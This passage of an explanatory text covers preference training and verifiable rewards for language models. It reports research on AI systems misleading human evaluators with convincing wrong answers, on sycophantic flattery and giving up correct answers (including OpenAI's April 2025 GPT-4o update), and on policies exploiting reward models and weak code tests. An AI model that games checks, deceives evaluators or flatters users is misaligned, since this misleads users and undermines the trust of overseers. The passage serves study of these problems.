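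Length matters more when replies can be long. AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which an AI judge compares a chatbot's replies with those of a standard opponent, favored chatbots that wrote more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this by fitting a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from the difference in length and other features, then calculating what the model would predict if the lengths were equal. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98. This closer match doesn't show that the voters were indifferent to length.

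They were not. In August 2024 LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The team added the style of the replies to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + *w* · difference in style)

The style features were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. A single fit to the votes estimates both the weights *w* and the chatbots' strengths. Suppose chatbots A and B are equally strong, but A's longer replies add 0.25 to the total. A then wins 56 percent of the votes, and a ranking without the style term would attribute A's lead to greater strength.

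The ranking changed when the team made this correction. Length had by far the largest effect, and Arena (the website's current name) describes the effects of formatting as minor by comparison. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone because newer chatbots seemed more expressive. A rival ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also corrects for how long a reply takes to load.

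These corrections can go too far. A reply may be longer because it contains something useful, in which case subtracting the effect of length would also remove some real quality. Arena acknowledges a similar problem in its work on tone, where positive replies might also be better ones, and notes that the analysis is only observational. An experiment that changed a reply's length or tone but not its content would provide clearer evidence.

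Developers have a strong reason to care about such votes. In April 2025 Meta entered one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the ranking and released a different one to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the website's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the ranked version for human preference. They changed their rules and added the public version.

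### What labelers disagree about

Many datasets contain only the majority's choice for each comparison, so the disagreement is lost before training starts. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual labels from two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labelers each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the examples with the most disagreement.

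The researchers counted a pair as divisive if labelers chose different replies and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the divisive pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. These were the most common:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
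| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Labelers as a group tend to favor longer replies, but individuals differ greatly in how much they want to read. For example, when one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one reply discussed the factors in 356 words, while another said in 53 words that it depends on the person.

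Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal preferences rather than mistakes. The table supports this, since errors in the replies contributed to at most a quarter of the cases. But the researchers inferred the causes from the replies without asking the labelers. If two careless labelers disagreed about a pair in which one reply happened to be longer, their disagreement could be mistaken for a difference in preference about length. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes.

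Reward models trained on these labels hardly distinguished divisive pairs of replies from clear ones. One type, trained to predict scores on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, scored the two replies an average of 1.57 points apart when labelers agreed on which was better and 1.22 points apart when they were divided. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice made the predicted differences smaller but did not help the models identify divisive pairs.

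The researchers' alternative predicts two numbers for each reply, an average rating and a spread. A plain answer and a joke might both average 3 out of 5, but nearly everyone gives the plain answer a 3, while the joke gets many 1s and 5s. On MultiPref, this model and a standard one each predicted individual choices with about 66 percent accuracy. The new model was better at finding disagreement. Given one pair of replies that readers disagreed about and one they agreed on, it picked out the divisive pair about 62 percent of the time, while standard models did slightly worse than guessing. The improvement is modest, but developers could use such a model to drop divisive pairs or give them less weight in training.

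AI judges have the same weakness. On MultiPref, a widely used judge picked a winner in 73 percent of the pairs on which people agreed and 74 percent of those on which they didn't. As a result, a judge can penalize a chatbot for a reasonable policy, such as asking users what they meant when a request is unclear. The judge gave those replies an average of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for replies that covered several interpretations of the request. A chatbot trained on these scores would rarely ask for clarification.

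### Whose favorite chatbot?

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to study disagreement between people as well as between labels. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants described their values and what they wanted from a chatbot, then had up to six conversations. They chose the topics, but the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

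People's stated preferences were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply. This fits Lambert's point about context, although the researchers note that the task's design may have contributed. Nearly everyone said factual accuracy was important, but people differed widely on whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 26.

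The ranking of the models depended on whom the researchers asked. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, one version of Llama was seven places lower in Asia, and one version of Mistral was seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr, a small open model, did very well in controversial conversations but not in ordinary ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since even random samples of 100 people could produce quite different rankings.

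They also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population as a whole liked less. Compared with representative groups of the same size, groups of 100 white participants in the US sample tended to choose models that suited the whole population slightly better but suited nonwhite participants less well.

Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45 percent of the time when shown alongside three others, compared with 25 percent by chance. Differences in taste don't explain all of the other 55 percent, because participants rated single replies, and a generally better model sometimes writes a worse one. But people who asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists, still gave different ratings.

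### Rewards for groups and individuals

If people want different things, a developer can train a reward model that takes the reader into account. The options range from learning one score for everyone to learning a separate score for each person, which takes far more comparisons than most users will ever make. *Beyond Consensus* recommends representing individuals and groups at separate levels and pooling their data in different ways.

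Partial pooling, a common statistical compromise, starts with the group's average and gives more weight to a person's own choices as they accumulate. Suppose readers choose the short reply 58 percent of the time, and the software treats that average as equal to ten of a new user's choices. If the user picks the short reply in four of their first five comparisons, the estimate for that user becomes (4 + 5.8)/15, or 65 percent. After 80 short choices out of 100, it becomes 78 percent. The user gets sensible replies at the start, and a few unusual choices don't change the chatbot much.

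There is still little evidence that such methods work for real people. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on personalized reward models relied on simulated disagreements, in which the researchers decided what the imaginary users liked and how common each taste was. A method that recovers two neat groups built into the data can still fail on real users, whose tastes overlap and change. PRISM allows a more realistic test because it links each rating to a participant's profile. Such profiles also create a privacy risk, particularly when the conversations concern religion or politics.

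### Getting what one prefers

A more basic objection is that people's preferences are not always good for them. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who wanted chatbots to seem more human, despite evidence that this can cause harm. Others wanted an "anti-woke" chatbot that would argue with them, while some preferred neutrality. The researchers ask whether there should be limits on what counts as legitimate feedback.

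Personalization makes this question more pressing. Suppose a population is evenly divided between two political camps, and members of each choose the reply that favors their own side nine times in ten. In the pooled data, each kind of reply wins half the time, so the score gap is zero and training favors neither side. A personalized reward model would learn a gap of 2.2 in each direction, and strong training would then make the chatbot give nearly everyone the reply that agrees with them. The same calculation made personalization attractive for short and long replies, but the reward model has no way to distinguish a harmless preference for brevity from a preference for being told one is right.

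Pooling preferences across users only partly protects against sycophancy. If users reveal their opinions in their messages, an ordinary reward model can also learn to favor replies that agree with them. A personalized model could do this even when a message doesn't reveal the user's opinions, and a user who saw only agreeable replies could not choose any other kind.

One possible compromise is to personalize length, format and technical level while keeping the same standards of accuracy and balance for everyone. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this would address much of the disagreement, since length and format were among its most common causes. But style can't always be separated from accuracy and balance, because a reader who always chooses the shortest answer to a medical question may be choosing one that leaves out a warning.

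## What happens when a model is trained too hard on a preference score

A preference score can fail even when all readers agree. Training pushes the policy toward high scores, where the reward model makes more mistakes. Eventually the replies get worse while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

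### Why the highest scores mislead

Suppose a reward model's score is a reply's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary by the same amount. A reply that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better than average, and the other point is luck. More generally, if quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve,

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

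Errors of this kind make the score too optimistic, but they can't explain why replies get worse, because expected quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to training, which moves the policy outside the range of replies the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep adding points for length long after it stops helping.

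### Two reward models that stopped agreeing

Bai and colleagues looked for this effect by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies on the scores from one reward model and used the other only for grading. A real improvement should raise both scores, so a rise in only the first would suggest that the policy was exploiting a flaw the first reward model had learned from its half of the data.

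The two scores rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the higher average score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Policies trained on small reward models eventually got poor scores from the largest one.

The test can't detect mistakes that both reward models make, and the two may share mistakes because they learned from the same pool of workers. So the researchers also asked workers to compare versions of a policy saved at different points in a later training run. The policy had improved a lot, but the workers' preferences did not match the reward model's predictions.

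### Measuring the peak

Finding the point where quality starts to fall takes a great many judgments, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies and used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

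They optimized with both reinforcement learning (PPO) and best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* replies to a prompt and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. Best-of-*n* doesn't change the model's parameters, but its output still differs from the original model's, with a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* for two constants fitted to the data. The true reward, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

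best-of-*n*: R = *d*(*a* − *b* · *d*)

reinforcement learning: R = *d*(*a* − *b* · log *d*)

In both formulas, *a* describes the early gain and *b* describes how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of 4, reached by keeping the best of about 148 replies, and falls to zero at a divergence of 16.

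For reinforcement learning, the slope is zero at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), where the reward peaks at *b* · *d*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 20 and the gain is 1.8. Reducing *b* to 0.3 moves the peak to a divergence of 106 and raises the gain to 3.1. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before the reward peaks. Larger reward models had this effect in the experiments because *b* fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while the researchers could use the same *a* for every size.

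The small reward model's score kept rising after the peak, roughly in proportion to *d*, so a developer watching only that score would have seen nothing wrong.

The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results well at *n* = 60,000.

More comparisons also helped, though less regularly than larger reward models. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Going over the same data four times did not change the true reward, while four times as much new data raised it substantially. A larger policy gained less from the training because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

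However, a limit on divergence that works for one method may be wrong for another. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar gain.

### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments used as the measure of true quality. The curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for length did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only feature that training exploits.

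Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data allows training to go. They used a larger stand-in for people, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain in true reward grew roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. While *K* is the smaller term, more optimization helps. Once it exceeds log *M*, the data is the limit, and further optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

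The possible gain grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of *M*. Increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises log *M* from 10.3 to 12.6, which increases the possible gain by only about 11 percent. The formula explained at least 97 percent of the variation in the researchers' tests, including those with noisy labels. But the tests used best-of-*n* and a direct reweighting of sampled replies, so they don't show how closely reinforcement learning would follow the formula.

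All of these curves use a model in place of people as the teacher. They are good evidence about what happens when a reward model copies its teacher imperfectly, but not about what happens when the teacher is wrong.

### When people make the mistake

Gao and colleagues explicitly acknowledged this omission. Labelers may choose a reply that only appears to do what they want, and a reward model that copied their choices perfectly would copy that mistake too. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More comparisons from the same people, or a larger reward model, would only have trained the hand to produce that false appearance more reliably.

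It isn't always clear which kind of error occurred. Bai and colleagues' reward models scored the confident but wrong account of US elections higher than an honest "I don't know", perhaps because people had written both replies. But the workers who supplied the comparisons did little fact-checking, so many of them might have chosen the same answer. The election example was the worst of three confident mistakes on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In all three, the reward model scored a well-written, misleading answer above an honest, unhelpful one.

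In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave participants between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, then compared their decisions with known answers. The tasks were difficult reading questions from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset.

Preference training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which participants approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but a wrong answer that looks right gets as much reward as a right one, and may be easier to produce on hard questions.

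The researchers also tried to detect the misleading answers with probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Probes had worked on models that other researchers deliberately trained to mislead, but they failed here. The time limit probably made the participants easier to fool, though labelers paid to get through many comparisons also have limited time.

### Telling users what they want to hear

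Sycophancy is the best-studied result of rewarding what people like. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five chatbots tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to have written it. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by as much as 27 percent, even though the user added "but I'm really not sure".

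The chatbots also backed down from correct answers when users challenged them. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 apologized and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 said it had made a mistake on 98 percent of the questions it had answered correctly.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether preference data encouraged this, using 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues. GPT-4 rated each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers trained a statistical model to predict people's choices from those ratings. The model was right 71.3 percent of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

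Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply people preferred, although no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance, but a reply can't both be truthful and agree with a user who is wrong.

When the researchers optimized replies against the reward model for Claude 2, which was trained on such data, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation and scored it with the same reward model. Best-of-*n* sampling with these scores gave more truthful replies, so the reward model could detect truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested.

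### How a small bias grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why training can either increase or decrease agreement with a false belief. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(*r*/β) is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones.

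That average depends heavily on the few highest scores. Suppose a user states something false and the reference model agrees 20 percent of the time. Every correction scores 0.5. Of the agreeing replies, 99 in 100 score 0, but one in 100 is so warm and persuasive that it scores 2. On average, corrections score 0.5 and agreeing replies score only 0.02.

| | Share of replies that agree with the false claim |
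|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% |
| Light training (β = 1) | 14% |
| Stronger training (β = 0.2) | 82% |

Light training reduces sycophancy, but after stronger training on the same reward, the model usually gives sycophantic replies. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would have wrongly concluded that the reward discourages sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreement higher than correction. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-*n* sampling then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

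They suspect, but did not test, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the replies, as Anthropic's workers did.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

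OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

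Most of the tests before release had looked good. OpenAI's standard evaluations covered areas such as math, coding and general helpfulness, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

That user trial was a weak safeguard. It relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks used for the new reward, so a model that had learned to earn clicks was likely to do well. The expert testers were the only independent check, and OpenAI later called its decision to overrule them "the wrong call".

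On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behavior. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when its metrics were good.

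OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed the new reward and kept the other changes, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from that reward.

### Is preference training the main cause?

Until recently, most researchers assumed that sycophancy came from preference training. Developers of some open models publish a copy from each stage of training, and several groups have now used these to check. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on three such models. The figures are percentages, and higher ones mean more sycophancy:

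| Test and model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a right answer: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandoning a right answer: OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandoning a right answer: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoing opinions: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Echoing opinions: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
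| Echoing opinions: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flattering advice: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Flattering advice: OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Flattering advice: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, which increased it in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase was 11.7 points, in how often OLMo 3 echoed opinions. It came during RLVR, where the rewards don't come from people's preferences.

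The result has an important gap because much of the supervised fine-tuning text came from other companies' chatbots, which had gone through preference training. The small models may have learned sycophancy by imitating chatbots that had learned it from people's preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains some of the earlier disagreement by separating two behaviors: accepting a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and dropping an answer after the user objects. Pretrained models already accepted such claims, and they gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. They mostly kept their answers when the user objected, while every model with further training was more likely to give them up. In Tülu 3 this tendency was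 strongest after supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs its confidence in the original answer. Yao and colleagues found that later training made models much more confident, so they changed their answers less often even when a claim influenced them just as much. If a test only counts changed answers, this added confidence can look like resistance to sycophancy.

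Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B emerged during its DPO stage. Six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected replies produced at least as much sycophancy. Removing up to 60,000 of the training examples most closely linked to sycophancy had little effect, so filtering out obvious flattery may not be enough to prevent it. This result conflicts less with Yang and colleagues' table once the models are compared, because OLMo 3 accounts for three of the four increases there.

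The human comparisons give only weak evidence that people generally prefer flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compares how often people chose the more agreeable of two replies with how often they chose the less agreeable one. The more agreeable reply led by 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries to capture different values.

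Much of that preference was reasonable because the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Arena's voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's labelers slightly favored the less agreeable one. How developers collect preferences, and from whom, can therefore matter more than any general human tendency to like praise.

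Bhattacharjee and colleagues found another source of sycophancy, which operates after training. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 points. This adds to the worry about personalized chatbots, since information about the user can be enough to make a model more sycophantic.

Sycophancy remains common in small open models. Yao and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. After a correct answer, the user replied "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong option, and the trained models switched to that option 61 to 100 percent of the time. The models answered without reasoning first, so these figures are a poor guide to how today's leading chatbots behave.

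The evidence suggests that preference training sometimes strengthens sycophancy, but that most of the sycophancy in these small models would remain without preference training. This is a narrower claim than researchers used to make.

### Limiting over-optimization

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but it does less than its wide use suggests. Gao and colleagues trained models with and without it and found the same true reward at a given KL divergence. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings, but it makes sense because the penalty measures how far the policy has moved, not whether it has improved.

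Stopping training early works if the developer knows when to stop, but the training score doesn't show when that is. A reward model trained on separate data can help, as in Bai and colleagues' experiment, and having people regularly compare the model's responses is better but slower. DeepSeek took the simpler precaution of keeping the preference-based part of R1's training short. None of these methods helps with an error that the judges share, because the judges' approval keeps rising with the score.

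Fresh comparisons, like those that Bai and colleagues collected each week, attack the cause more directly by teaching the reward model about the replies that training now produces. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. Dividing a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds

*b* · *d* · log *k*

to the true reward. In the earlier example with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, one round of training to the peak gained 1.8 points. Covering the same distance in four rounds would gain 4.3. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances simply add up, neither of which the researchers tested. Bai and colleagues' experiment with equal amounts of data does support the general idea, since workers preferred the policy trained partly on newer comparisons. But if labelers can't spot a wrong answer, asking them again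 won't help.

Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. If three models give a reply 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5, the average is 1.1, but a cautious developer could use the lowest score as the reward, so that a reply needs a high score from all three to earn a high reward. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which such ensembles reduced over-optimization. Ensembles help most when the reward models make different mistakes. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many mistakes, and if all three prefer confident wrong answers, those answers would still earn high rewards.

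Developers can counter sycophancy by subtracting points from replies that agree with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest deduction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example where stronger training raised agreement from 20 to 82 percent, taking 0.58 points off every agreeing reply would keep it at 20 percent. They proved that this deduction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but did not try it on a real model. They cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-*n* sampling.

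The deduction requires software that can detect when a reply endorses a user's mistake, which is hard when the reply does so only through emphasis or by tactfully not mentioning the mistake. Any such detector will make errors, and a model trained against it can learn to exploit them.

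## How math and code answers are checked and rewarded

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker replaces the reward model. It needs no labelers, but each kind of checker examines only part of an answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce whatever the checker accepts.

### Matching a final answer

For most math problems, the checker has an answer key. It finds the final answer in the reply, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the key. It doesn't check the reasoning, so if the problem is 17 × 24, a reply that ends with 408 gets the full reward even if the model guessed or made two errors that canceled out.

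Even finding the answer in a reply can be difficult. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) treated the last number in the reply as the answer to grade-school problems. On harder problems, models often ignored the requested format, so the team looked for the answer in three ways. This sometimes raised a model's test score by up to 10 points without any change to the model.

The answer key can also be wrong or incomplete. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. In one, researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as false labels, but 16.4 percent of them were right.

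### Running tests on code

Software checks a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A program that passes works on those inputs but may fail on others. For example, if the tests for a prime-number function try only 2, 7, 9 and 10, a program that accepts 2 and every odd number except 9 will pass, even though it wrongly accepts 15.

Larger tasks use real software projects. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes the usual setup, in which the model gets a description of a bug and a copy of the project from before someone fixed it. The reward depends on hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. These tests don't measure whether the new code is secure or easy to maintain unless someone wrote tests for that.

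Models' pass rates on HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, fell by as much as 19 to 29 percent when researchers used 80 times as many tests to check the answers, according to Gupta and Joshi.

### Checking a formal proof

A proof checker examines the reasoning. In Lean, the best-known system, people or models write a mathematical statement and its proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and whatever assumptions the proof uses.

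The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a careless translation of a problem involving subtraction may change its meaning. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults, including some statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. A model can earn a reward for proving a trivial statement without doing the intended mathematics, and it can never earn one when the statement is unprovable.

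### Scoring replies against each other

A common way to train on these rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced to reduce the cost of training. GRPO replaces PPO's value function with the average reward of a group of replies that the policy writes to the same question. For each reply *i*,

A_i = (*r*_i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

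Suppose 4 of 16 replies are right, and the checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right reply gets a value of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong reply gets −0.58. Every token gets its reply's value, so any mistaken steps in a right reply become more likely too. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and the KL penalty.

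Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight:

| Right answers out of 16 | Each right reply | Each wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Because the model learns nothing from a group that is all right or all wrong, question difficulty has to suit the model. If a model solves a question with probability *p*, the chance that 16 replies include both right and wrong answers is

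1 − *p*¹⁶ − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

The chance that 16 replies include both right and wrong answers is 81 percent for a question the model solves one time in ten, but only 15 percent for one it solves either once or 99 times in a hundred. The developer pays for all 16 replies regardless, so very hard and very easy questions waste money.

Some developers filter out groups in which every reply earned the same reward. Others choose the questions in advance. Gui, for example, ran models on each candidate task several times and looked for tasks whose rewards varied widely. The set of useful questions also changes during training, as some stop being too hard and others become too easy.

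### What RLVR added to Tülu 3

The Tülu 3 team used RLVR as the final stage of training, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They used PPO rather than GRPO and gave a reply 10 points if it passed the check and 0 if it didn't. These are the results for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 42.0 | 43.7 |
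| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of all tests | 64.4 | 64.8 |

The gains were modest and mostly limited to the skills that the checkers rewarded. The 70-billion-parameter model did not improve on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5, but the largest model's MATH score rose from 59.9 to 67.3. The MATH and IFEval gains probably look slightly larger because the team used those scores to choose which saved version of the model to release.

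Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the checker's. The checker alone gave better results on GSM8K, and the combination made scores on other tests more erratic. A checkable reward did not prevent over-optimization. When the team weakened the KL penalty and let the policy move further from the reference model, the policy's average score across all tests usually fell.

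### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek tested how far checkable rewards could take a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the resulting model, R1-Zero, which learned without any human examples of reasoning after pretraining. (Its pretraining text very likely included plenty of worked solutions.)

DeepSeek's reward gave equal weight to correctness and format. A program checked math answers against a key and ran tests on code. To earn the format reward, the model had to put its reasoning between a pair of tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it had found that policies exploited them during large-scale training.

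Training ran for 10,400 steps. In each step, the policy wrote 16 replies to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million replies over the whole run. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor's score. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7 percent.

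The replies also became much longer. The model started to recheck its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. The reward did not directly score length or rechecking, so both probably increased because they made a correct answer more likely. Some of the improvement also came from a higher length limit, which the developers doubled to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200. Accuracy and length both jumped after the change.

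R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese because the reward didn't measure readability. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek began with several thousand readable examples, added a reward for staying in one language, and later used some preference training. The language reward slightly reduced the model's performance.

Both projects are now dated. By late 2026, AI systems had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, so a high school contest is a poor test of the strongest ones. Coding agents now work on whole software projects with substantial autonomy. Gui writes that the models behind these agents are trained mostly with verifiable rewards. That doesn't show how much of their ability comes from RLVR, and researchers still dispute whether the method teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones.

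### Right answers that checkers reject

Checkers that compare answers by fixed rules rarely accept wrong answers but often reject right ones. In results that Gupta and Joshi cite, at least 99 percent of the math answers such checkers accepted were right. But they rejected 7 to 14 percent of right answers on average, and 42 to 65 percent on general science questions.

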